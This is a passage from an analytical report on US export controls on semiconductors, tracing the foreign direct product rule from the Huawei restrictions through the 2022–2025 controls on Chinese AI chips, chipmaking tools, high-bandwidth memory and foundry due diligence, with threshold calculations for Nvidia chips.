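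The timing suggests that the FDPR caused the steep fall in Huawei's phone shipments. Shipments grew in 2019, even though Huawei spent more than half of that year on the Entity List, and fell steeply only after the September 2020 deadline. In the last quarter of 2020, Huawei shipped 42% fewer phones than a year earlier, according to IDC, while still using some stockpiled chips.

Other factors also hurt Huawei's phone sales. Google stopped giving new Huawei phones its apps and Android support after the 2019 listing, which did heavy damage outside China, where buyers expect Google's services. Liu said in June 2019 that demand from Huawei had already dropped (Taipei Times, 2019). Huawei made up for the loss by selling more phones in China, where Google's services are not available. Sales later fell in China too, which is a reason to blame the missing chips for the collapse. The pandemic also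 reduced demand for phones in 2020, but it cannot explain Huawei's decline in 2021, when the world market recovered.

The largest complication is Honor, the cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020. Huawei said that Honor shipped more than 70 million phones a year. After the sale, those phones counted as another company's, which could account for nearly half of the drop of roughly 154 million phones in Huawei's shipments between 2020 and 2021. But Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get components for it, so most of this loss also resulted from the FDPR. China as a whole lost much less than Huawei did, because Honor could buy American chips again once it had a new owner.

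The rule also hurt Huawei's network business indirectly. In July 2020 the British government ordered telecom companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Its cybersecurity agency had concluded that Huawei would have to replace chips that depended on American technology with parts whose security Britain could not assure.

American licenses slightly reduced the harm to Huawei. Qualcomm obtained permission in late 2020 to sell Huawei 4G phone chips, so Huawei launched flagship phones in 2021 without 5G, when its competitors all offered it.

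### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had published a theory of this kind of power, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that global networks tend to grow unevenly. New participants connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Many people had instead expected globalization to spread power widely, since trade makes countries depend on each other.

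A government can use such a hub to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Besides the uneven network, the government needs effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions, laws and norms that allow it to use that jurisdiction, such as an agency empowered to give orders to a crucial company on its soil.

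The chip industry fits the first part of the theory well. The second condition also held by 2020, because the Export Control Reform Act had given BIS broad powers and exempted its rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. BIS rewrote the FDPR twice in about three months. The panopticon effect appeared too, as Ford wrote that the Entity listing had shown Washington for the first time what Huawei was getting from American industry, because suppliers had to describe their sales when they applied for licenses.

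Huawei's case suggests that a state can control a foreign hub if it controls something the hub cannot do without. TSMC is outside American territory, but its dependence on American machines gave it a reason to obey BIS. This makes the theory's requirement of jurisdiction over the hub easier to meet than it first appears, but it also makes the power more fragile, because the hub could in principle find another supplier.

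### Building around the chokepoint

Farrell and Newman raised the main objection that follows from that fragility, which is that using a chokepoint gives everyone who depends on it a reason to find alternatives. The target will invest in replacements, and third parties may do the same for fear of being targeted next. In May 2020, ArentFox Schiff asked what would stop foreign chipmakers from removing American equipment from their factories wherever a foreign alternative existed.

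Huawei did get around the rule to some extent. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, slightly above the 2019 figure. Chinese chipmakers that had preferred foreign tools now had a strong reason to try domestic ones. But SMIC made that processor largely with imported machines, several years after TSMC had begun making chips of a similar generation. TSMC and Samsung kept their American equipment. Removing it would have meant replacing many specialized machines at once and requalifying production to regain one customer.

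The Chinese government had also been spending heavily on its chip industry since well before 2019, so American controls cannot have caused all of the later investment. They probably made it more urgent and made Chinese companies more willing to buy inferior domestic products. The objection is therefore right about the direction of change but leaves its speed largely unaddressed. If replacing a chokepoint takes ten or fifteen years, a government may still think it worth using, particularly if it expects those years to matter most.

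### The Russia rules

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. BIS issued two new foreign direct product rules the same day and extended them to Belarus a week later.

The first rule covered foreign-made items going to Russia if they were of any type on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of specifically controlled goods, and their makers had used specified American technology, software or equipment. The second rule applied to purchases by Russian military organizations, which BIS marked with footnote 3 on the Entity List. It covered nearly all products made with controlled American technology, including ordinary ones on no control list. This footnote 3 rule closely resembled the Huawei rule of August 2020, and the country rule applied the same method to a whole economy.

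BIS added a new exemption for partner countries. It waived the license requirements under both rules for goods shipped from countries that had adopted, or had said they would adopt, substantially similar controls. A German company selling a German machine to Russia had to apply to the German authorities but not to BIS.

The first list had 32 partners: the 27 members of the European Union, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea was not on it, so its electronics and car companies might need American licenses for their Russian business. Its government hurried to announce matching controls and sent its trade minister to Washington. BIS added South Korea in early March, then Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April. Taiwan was added later.

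The Huawei rules had no similar provision. BIS consulted manufacturers about the transition period, but it did not offer Taiwan or any other government a way to replace American licensing with its own. Many allied governments still allowed Huawei equipment in their networks in May 2020, and few would probably have passed matching controls if BIS had made the offer.

The invasion explains much of the difference. European governments wanted to cut off Russia's military industry, whereas in 1982 they had wanted the Siberian pipeline. The exemption also largely removed the old complaint about sovereignty, which agreement on the goal would not have done by itself. Each partner's companies answered to their own government under their own law, and no partner government had to accept the American theory that jurisdiction follows technology. The partners also benefited from the FDPR because it still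 applied to sellers in countries that had not joined, who might otherwise have taken the business that European and Japanese companies were giving up.

South Korea's experience shows that allies consented under some pressure. The United States had asked its allies for parallel action in the 1950s, but in 2022 it made such action a condition of exemption from the rule. BIS later used country exemptions in its rules on chipmaking tools, where allies were much less sure that they shared the US goal.

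## 2022 and 2023: controls on advanced chips for all of China

The Russia rules applied to a whole economy and had the support of more than thirty partner governments. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted alone in issuing controls on advanced chips for all of China. Until then, it had relied mainly on the Entity List against Chinese technology companies, so a company that was not on the list could usually buy the same AI chips as anyone else. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) required a license to send an advanced AI chip to any buyer in China, civilian or military. BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

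BIS justified the wider scope by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that Ford had cited against Huawei. If civilian companies share technology with the armed forces, a seller can't tell from the buyer's name where a chip will end up. BIS said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens.

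The Biden administration had also adopted a more ambitious goal. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, *American Journal of International Law*, 2023). Under that goal, almost any progress in Chinese computing becomes a security concern, even if nobody can link it to a weapon.

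### Three product rules

The October 2022 rule created two new versions of the FDPR and expanded the Entity List version.

The advanced computing FDPR covered chips above a performance threshold, and computers that contained them, if their makers had used listed American technology, software or equipment. The rule applied only if the seller knew that the item was going to China, or into another controlled product that was going there. For example, a Taiwanese company that built such chips into servers for a hospital in Shanghai would have needed an American license.

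The same FDPR also covered some exports from China. If a Chinese company designed an advanced chip with American software, it needed an American license to send the production files to a foundry abroad. The foundry could not lawfully use files sent without a license. BIS explained that chips designed by Chinese companies and made outside China had previously reached the Chinese military.

The supercomputer FDPR covered a much wider range of products, including ordinary chips made with the listed technology. It applied if the seller knew the product would go into a supercomputer in China or help build or maintain one. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion double-precision calculations a second, or 200 quadrillion single-precision ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Nvidia's published figures imply that about 1,500 of its H100 chips would be enough, so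 a large AI data center can qualify. A Korean company that sold standard memory chips to a Chinese server maker would have needed a license if it knew the servers were for such a machine.

Exporters complained that a Chinese customer could upgrade an ordinary computer into a controlled supercomputer without the seller knowing. BIS answered that sellers only had to assess information they received in the normal course of business. It expected five license applications a year under its control on supercomputers, perhaps because few sellers would apply for a license that BIS had said it would probably refuse.

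BIS added a footnote 4 to the Entity List version of the rule and applied it to 28 Chinese organizations already on the list. They included national supercomputing centers, universities, the processor designer Phytium and AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek. The product scope was almost the same as in the Huawei rule of August 2020, with two categories of encryption software and technology added, according to JD Supra. The end-user scope was also the same, covering any deal in which one of the 28 took part and any item that would go into a product they made, bought or ordered. A foundry in Taiwan therefore needed a license to make even a slow processor for Phytium.

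BIS read the footnote 4 rule broadly. One company asked whether a seller needs a license to supply a foreign-made part to a buyer who will add it to a listed company's product, if the listed company has no role in the work and the finished product is not for its use. BIS replied that the seller does, because adding the part continues the listed company's production process. On that reading, a supplier of Korean memory could be liable under American law if it sells to a Brazilian firm that adds the memory to servers bought from Sugon, one of the 28.

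In October 2023 BIS put two more Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries under footnote 4.

### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The product rules took effect on 21 October 2022, but the restriction on US persons began on 12 October, five days after BIS released the rule. It required them to get a license before shipping anything to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips, helping others ship it, or servicing equipment there. The restriction applied specifically to items that were not subject to the EAR, such as a Japanese machine with no relevant American technology in it.

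A factory counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the processing, at the 16/14-nanometer generation or later, or with three-dimensional transistors
- flash memory with at least 128 layers
- working memory, or DRAM, at 18 nanometers or less

Americans who did not know what a Chinese chip factory made still needed a license to deal in listed chipmaking tools, materials, software or technology for it.

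The legal basis was indirect, because the Export Control Reform Act covers Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction but does not mention chip factories. BIS therefore announced that work for advanced Chinese factories "could involve" support for such weapons. One commenter asked why an American who knew of no weapons use should need a license because of a BIS theory. BIS replied that China's use of chips in its weapons programs justified a stricter duty to check for weapons use.

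The restriction on US persons affected factories faster than any product rule could, because a factory can run for months on the machines and parts it already has but needs engineers every day to maintain them. The restriction also depended on the engineer's passport or green card, so no one had to trace a machine's technology back to the United States. Within weeks, many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry had resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other duties, according to the *American Journal of International Law*. The memory maker YMTC asked core American staff to leave. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

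TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix faced the same problem at their factories in China, and the Commerce Department soon gave the three companies one-year licenses. China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40% in November 2022. That drop was probably due more to the new controls on the equipment itself, and one month's trade figure is weak evidence anyway.

The restriction on US persons was easier to avoid in the long run. Commenters pointed out that a factory could replace an American engineer with someone of another nationality, and that foreign companies might stop hiring Americans at all. They also noted that many US persons have never lived in the United States. One commenter warned that China might pay Americans to give up their citizenship. BIS said it "highly discourages" this and cautioned that people who did so should not assume they could return. In 2023 it exempted clerical work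 and clarified that the restriction did not bind a foreign employer unless the employer knew that an employee was a US person and was violating the restriction.

### The 2022 thresholds and Nvidia's reply

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions. First, its processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800. A chip that did 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations, would reach that threshold. Second, it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS was trying to single out chips that work well in large groups, because training a large AI model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

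Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip from 2020 to 2022, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set both thresholds with this chip in mind. The faster H100 also met them.

Nvidia then designed versions for China that reached the rule's threshold for processing performance but not the one for link speed. The A800 had the same processing performance as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Nvidia could legally sell both in China without a license.

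The slower links made training less efficient but did not prevent it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already reached a similar view in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it wrote that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### The October 2023 thresholds

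The 2023 rule dropped the speed of a chip's links as a test, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) noted, which made the A800 and H800 subject to licensing at once. BIS kept the number 4,800 but renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly, because companies had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning of "operation". It also added a second measure, performance density:

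TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the speed on a chip's data sheet. If a chip has different speeds for different bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data do not count. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimeters, of processor silicon made with three-dimensional transistors.

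BIS added the density criterion to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining several smaller chips. Four small chips can match the performance of one large chip while each stays below the 4,800 limit, but chips efficient enough to be worth combining will have a high density.

The thresholds divided chips into two tiers. Exporters needed a license to ship data center chips in the upper tier to China, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. For chips in the lower tier, they could ship without a license if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

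| Tier | A chip belongs to it if | Or if |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is at least 4,800 | TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| Lower | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Exporters could use the notification procedure for those above that threshold, which mattered for a few high-end gaming chips.

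For example, Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the upper threshold. The processor measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier's first threshold. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the circuitry switched off. The density formula still counts the whole area of 814 square millimeters, so the H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the 3.2 in the second threshold. The H20 therefore needed neither a license nor a notification.

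A fast version of the B300, from Nvidia's more recent Blackwell generation, performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. Its two pieces of silicon total roughly 1,600 square millimeters, so its density is about 37.

The next table applies both sets of thresholds to a sale to an ordinary, unlisted buyer in China.

| Chip | TPP | Links, gigabytes per second | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
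|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No license | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No license | No license |
| B300 | 60,000 | 1,800 | about 37 | License | License |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP, and the B300 has about 25 times the H20's. Because the thresholds are fixed, the gap between the chips Chinese companies can freely buy and those everyone else can buy grows with each generation, which fits Sullivan's goal.

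But TPP measures only arithmetic performance. When a chip runs a trained model, its speed is often limited more by how fast it can read data from memory than by how fast it can calculate, and the H20's memory is faster than the standard H100's. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them. The US government did not require an export license for it until April 2025.

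### From China to third countries

BIS had also found a geographical gap in the controls. It cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China that contained such chips. BIS responded with two changes in the October 2023 rule, both in force since 17 November 2023.

The first was the headquarters test, which required a license to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent was based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counted 22 countries in Group D:5, all under arms embargoes. Under this test, a chip sent to a company incorporated in Singapore, with Singaporean managers and a data center in Johor, needs a license if the company's ultimate parent is in Beijing.

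The headquarters test classifies buyers by where their parent company is based, so it treats the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. The US government had applied the same idea to a supplier in the pipeline dispute, when it treated the French subsidiary of a Texan company as American.

The second change extended the destination-based license requirement for advanced chips beyond China and Macau. It now covered every country in three of the EAR's groups of higher-risk destinations, except those that also belonged to its groups of close partners. This came to more than forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS widened the advanced computing FDPR to match, so an advanced chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Riyadh became subject to the EAR. BIS said it wanted to block diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI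 commercial and research ties" to China.

BIS meant to approve most applications for the added countries that were not under an arms embargo, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent. Even so, a Saudi company with no Chinese owner or customer now had to wait for a license, which BIS could refuse or grant with conditions. BIS also learned from each application who was buying advanced chips and what for. In 2022 a distributor in Singapore mainly needed to know whether a chip would end up in China, but from November 2023 it also had to find out who owned its customers, including local ones.

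The headquarters test applied to whoever received the chips, so it did not cover a Chinese company that rented computing power from a Malaysian company's data center. A commenter had warned BIS that Chinese companies could get around the controls this way. BIS shared the concern and asked the public for ideas, but it did not regulate such remote access in 2023.

### Acting before the allies agreed

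BIS described the 2022 chip controls as unilateral and promised to replace them with multilateral controls if an international export control group adopted them. It planned to propose them to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but that group includes Russia and decides by consensus, which was unlikely eight months after the invasion of Ukraine. An official who briefed reporters on the rule acknowledged that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

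Allied governments mostly avoided public protest and bargained over their own companies' interests. The Dutch trade minister said that the Netherlands would make its own assessment and would not simply copy the American measures. By December 2022 the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly agreed to adopt their own controls on chipmaking equipment. In November 2022 Germany blocked the sale of a chip factory to a Chinese-owned company, and Britain ordered another Chinese-owned company to reverse its takeover of one. Both governments acted under their own investment laws, so these decisions are weak evidence of their view of the FDPR. China called the American controls "technological bullying" and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December.

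Industry was more openly critical. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, so other companies would either break it by accident or refuse lawful business to be safe. Another warned that unilateral controls would alienate allies, without whom the United States could not keep a large lead. A third argued that applying the FDPR to less sensitive goods would drive foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American technology, and wanted BIS to limit the China rules to goods that already needed a license for China. BIS refused but said it was watching for signs of such redesign.

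One commenter said that if BIS could not persuade allies to adopt similar controls, it should let Americans supply civilian customers in China with anything that foreign competitors readily offered in the same quality and quantity. BIS said only that it would keep the rules under review.

BIS defended moving quickly mainly by arguing that delay would have helped China. It said that if the 2022 rule had taken effect after a six-month wait, Chinese buyers could have used that time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The same reasoning applies to waiting for allies, since the Japanese and Dutch controls did not take effect until the summer and autumn of 2023.

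This defense is stronger for chips than for machines. The leading AI chips were American designs that TSMC made with American equipment, so Washington could stop their sale without anyone else's consent. Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell China many machines that the American rules did not cover, and Chinese factories had months to order them. Even for chips, Chinese buyers had about a year under the 2022 thresholds to stock up on the A800 and H800. By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

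## 2023 to early 2026: foreign toolmakers and foreign chip factories

The October 2022 controls stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying China's most advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell there. The American companies complained that they were losing Chinese orders to foreign competitors. The US government therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the same kinds of equipment.

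### The Dutch and Japanese controls

ASML had never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, had withheld the license since 2019. In 2022 Washington asked that ASML also stop selling China its best immersion lithography machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. These are a generation behind extreme ultraviolet machines, but a factory can make 7-nanometer chips with them by exposing each layer several times, as SMIC did for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Washington wanted Japan to control machines that etch, coat and clean wafers, as well as lithography machines.

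BIS could have acted without either government by writing an FDPR for chipmaking tools or lowering the 25% de minimis threshold. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources built in San Diego, but these apparently make up less than 25% of the machines' value.

The United States had good reasons to try persuasion first. Intel and Micron depend on ASML's machines, so a threat to cut off ASML would have been about as hard to believe as a threat to cut off TSMC. Dutch and Japanese officials can inspect their toolmakers' records and stop shipments at the port, which BIS cannot do. A rule based on American parts would also have given the toolmakers a reason to replace those parts.

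The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 and did not publish its terms. Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment in March and enforced them from 23 July. Exporters needed an individual license for each sale unless the buyer was in one of 42 friendly countries and territories. The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September. It required a license to send some deposition equipment, and ASML's immersion lithography machines from the NXT:2000i model upward, outside the European Union. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

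Both companies had a lot of business at risk. China accounted for about 14% of ASML's sales in 2022 and roughly a quarter of Tokyo Electron's. But the new controls did not cover most older machines, and Chinese factories hurried to buy them. China's share of ASML's sales rose to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, and its share of Tokyo Electron's passed 40% in the year to March 2024.

In October 2023 BIS went further than the Dutch had by cutting the de minimis threshold to zero for two slightly older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. ASML therefore had to apply to Washington for export licenses. The requirement did not apply if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands regained authority over these exports by adopting the American restriction in September 2024, and ASML then applied to the Dutch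 government instead.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had told allies the United States might use the FDPR if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology.

### The chip-tool rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule created two new foreign direct product rules (FDPRs), one for advanced chipmaking tools and one for particular Chinese factories, but exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan. It also added eight product categories to the control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

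BIS explained that Chinese companies had kept buying foreign versions of machines that American suppliers could not sell them. It argued that foreign machines made with American technology should face the same controls as American ones.

The chip-tool FDPR covers specified advanced machines when the seller knows they are going to Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A machine can meet the product scope in the usual ways, through the technology or equipment used to make it, or merely because it contains something, such as a chip, from a factory with listed American equipment. Suppose a Korean company builds an etching machine entirely from Korean, Japanese and German parts, except for one small control chip from a foundry in Taiwan. If the foundry made that chip with an American machine, the etcher is subject to the EAR when it is shipped to China. BIS judged American tools so common in chip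 factories that it presumed every chip was made with at least one of them. A seller whose machine contains any chip must therefore assume that the machine meets the product scope unless its own checks show otherwise.

Voetelink had already called the FDPR's link to the United States the thinnest imaginable, and this version weakens it further. The American contribution is a machine used to make a component of another machine, and the seller and buyer may never have dealt with an American company.

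Without a change to the de minimis threshold, the FDPR might have missed a machine whose only chip was made in the United States, because the rule covers machines with chips from foreign factories. BIS therefore set the threshold at zero for the same advanced tools if they contain an American-made chip of a listed kind and are going to the same countries. It did the same for a wider range of tools going to the factories marked with a new footnote 5 on the Entity List.

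### Footnote 5

A companion rule added 140 entries to the Entity List. BIS put nine under footnote 5, along with seven companies already on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). These 16 included several SMIC plants. BIS chose organizations it thought were helping, or could help, China make advanced chips.

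The footnote 5 rule defines the buyers it covers in much the same way as the Huawei rule of August 2020, but it applies only to chipmaking equipment and its parts, including many less advanced machines that the general tool rule leaves out. It does not require a Korean company to get a license to sell an office computer to a footnote 5 factory. This makes the rule easier to defend against Teter's objection to Entity List rules that cover ordinary goods.

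BIS also made some allowance for foreign competition. It reviews an application case by case if another foreign supplier could provide a machine with the same function without an American license, unless the company's entry on the list sets a different policy. This partly addresses exporters' complaint in 2022 that their lost sales did nothing to stop China.

Six weeks later, in January 2025, BIS extended the footnote 5 controls to any facility of concern that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, even if the facility is not on the list. Toolmakers could therefore no longer rely on checking a customer's name against it.

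### High-bandwidth memory

The December rule also controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in AI accelerators. Chinese companies designed their own accelerators, but BIS found that they relied on imported HBM.

BIS defined the control by a ratio:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

An HBM stack needs a license for China if its bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. All the HBM in production in December 2024 exceeded that limit. For example, an HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second, so if it covers 110 square millimeters, its density is about 7.4. BIS chose a ratio because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let buyers use more, smaller stacks instead.

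The license requirement applies to shipments to Macau or Country Group D:5 countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS presumes it will deny licenses for those companies and approve them for foreign-owned buyers in China. The HBM control covers only loose stacks. Once a packaging company has joined the memory to a processor, the control on the finished chip applies instead.

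An exception allows some older memory, with a density below 3.3, to go to packaging plants in China. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of close partners that includes South Korea, and the chip's designer must buy the memory directly. The finished chip must generally stay below the thresholds for controlled AI chips. If the packaging plant is not American or allied, it must send the finished chips back so that the seller can count the stacks. If the seller finds a discrepancy of more than 1%, it must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report it to BIS if it cannot.

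No country received an exemption from the HBM control. Two of the three main suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, but their factories use American machines, so the United States did not need South Korea's consent.

### Which countries BIS excluded

BIS listed 33 countries whose companies can ship the newly covered tools to China without an American license. They are Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among them.

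The next table shows the license requirements that the December rules created for a seller with no Chinese parent. The "short list" is a category of tools that includes somewhat older immersion lithography machines.

| Shipped from | Advanced tool to any buyer in China | Less advanced tool to a footnote 5 factory | HBM to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan | No license | No license | License |
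| South Korea | License, unless Korea has equivalent controls | License for the short list only, unless Korea has equivalent controls | License |
| Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel | License, unless the country has equivalent controls | License for all covered tools, or for the short list only if the seller's parent is in an excluded country | License |

For advanced tools, the exclusion depends on where the seller ships from. Tokyo Electron can send an etcher from Japan to Shanghai without a BIS license, but it needs one to send the same machine from a warehouse in Singapore. The exclusion does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, even though Germany is on the list of exempt countries.

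BIS said it chose the countries because their governments belonged to multilateral export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and had the legal authority to control the most important tools. This could explain why BIS left out Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which are not Wassenaar members, but not why it left out South Korea, which has been a member since 1996 and had also joined the controls on Russia.

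The Netherlands and Japan were more likely exempted because they had already restricted their main toolmakers and could restrict them further. In 2024, American officials reportedly urged South Korea to restrict its toolmakers too, but it had not done so by December. Most of the other exempt countries make few or none of the machines, so exempting Greece or Iceland had no downside for Washington.

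The terms were also unequal. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt by name and did not have to match every American control. South Korea and the others could get an exemption for advanced tools only by adding the same item to their own control lists and applying the same license review policy as BIS. South Korea would then be taking responsibility for an American policy toward one of its largest export markets.

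The exclusion of Singapore and Malaysia mattered for a different reason, because Applied Materials and Lam Research have large factories there. The United States is not one of the 33 countries either, so an American toolmaker gains nothing by shipping to a footnote 5 factory from Singapore or Malaysia instead of from home.

The United States therefore needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict those countries' machines without a confrontation, and it gave up its own licensing power in return. It did not seek similar cooperation from Singapore or Malaysia. The bargain with the Dutch and Japanese is not permanent because BIS can change the list, and a bill before Congress in December 2026 would require further tool controls.

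### What a foundry must prove

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned next to foundries, after TSMC discovered that some of its chips had reached Huawei. In its due diligence rule of January 2025, BIS concluded that a foundry often could not tell what it was making. The customer's contract might bar it from examining the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge even with the file. Another company could also combine several modest chips into one powerful package.

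The rule relies instead on facts that a foundry or packaging company can check. It presumes that any logic chip is a controlled data center chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or with three-dimensional transistors, wherever the chip is going.

The foundry can rebut the presumption by showing that a trusted company designed the chip. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no South Korean company. Until 13 April 2026, the foundry could also rely on any designer from Taiwan or certain partner countries if the designer had no Chinese parent and supplied information about itself. The foundry had to pass this information to BIS every quarter. Since that date, the foundry can rely on such a designer only for 180 days after the designer applies for approved status.

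If the designer does not qualify, the foundry can package the chip itself outside Macau and Country Group D:5 countries and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule estimates the number for each piece of silicon as follows:

Approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the silicon

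At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter chip has about 25 billion transistors and passes, but a package containing two of these chips has about 50 billion and fails, whatever the customer says they are for.

An outside packaging company can make the same attestation if it is on a second approved list, which began with 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor and Samsung. BIS sharply narrowed this route in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

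As issued, the rule did not stop Chinese companies from using foreign foundries. A Chinese designer could never join the approved list, but its chips could still qualify if they had few enough transistors. In May 2025 Xiaomi launched a phone processor that TSMC had made on one of its most advanced processes. The chip had 19 billion transistors, well below the limit.

BIS did not need permission from Taiwan or South Korea for any of this, but it relied on the foundries, which had to vet their customers and report on them. BIS observed that it is easier to regulate the very few companies that can make such chips than their many customers. The quarterly reports also gave Washington information about who was designing advanced chips around the world, which is what Farrell and Newman meant by the panopticon effect.

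### Foreign-owned factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. All these plants use American machines. One-year licenses that BIS granted in October 2022 had kept them running, but the companies wanted longer-lasting authorization.

Validated end user (VEU) status, which BIS created in 2007, lets suppliers send approved items to a named plant without individual licenses. In October 2023 BIS extended it to cover most of what the Korean plants needed, and in 2024 it gave TSMC's Nanjing plant similar treatment. VEU status had no fixed end date, but BIS could withdraw it.

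BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that it would revoke the validated end-user status of the Korean-owned plants in China, effective 31 December. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that the change would produce 1,000 more license applications a year. TSMC soon received notice that its Nanjing plant would lose the same status on the same day, Fortune (2025) reported. TSMC had less at stake than the Korean owners. The Nanjing plant makes chips with 16-nanometer and older processes and brought in about 2.4% of the company's revenue in 2024, according to heise's *Fab in China*.

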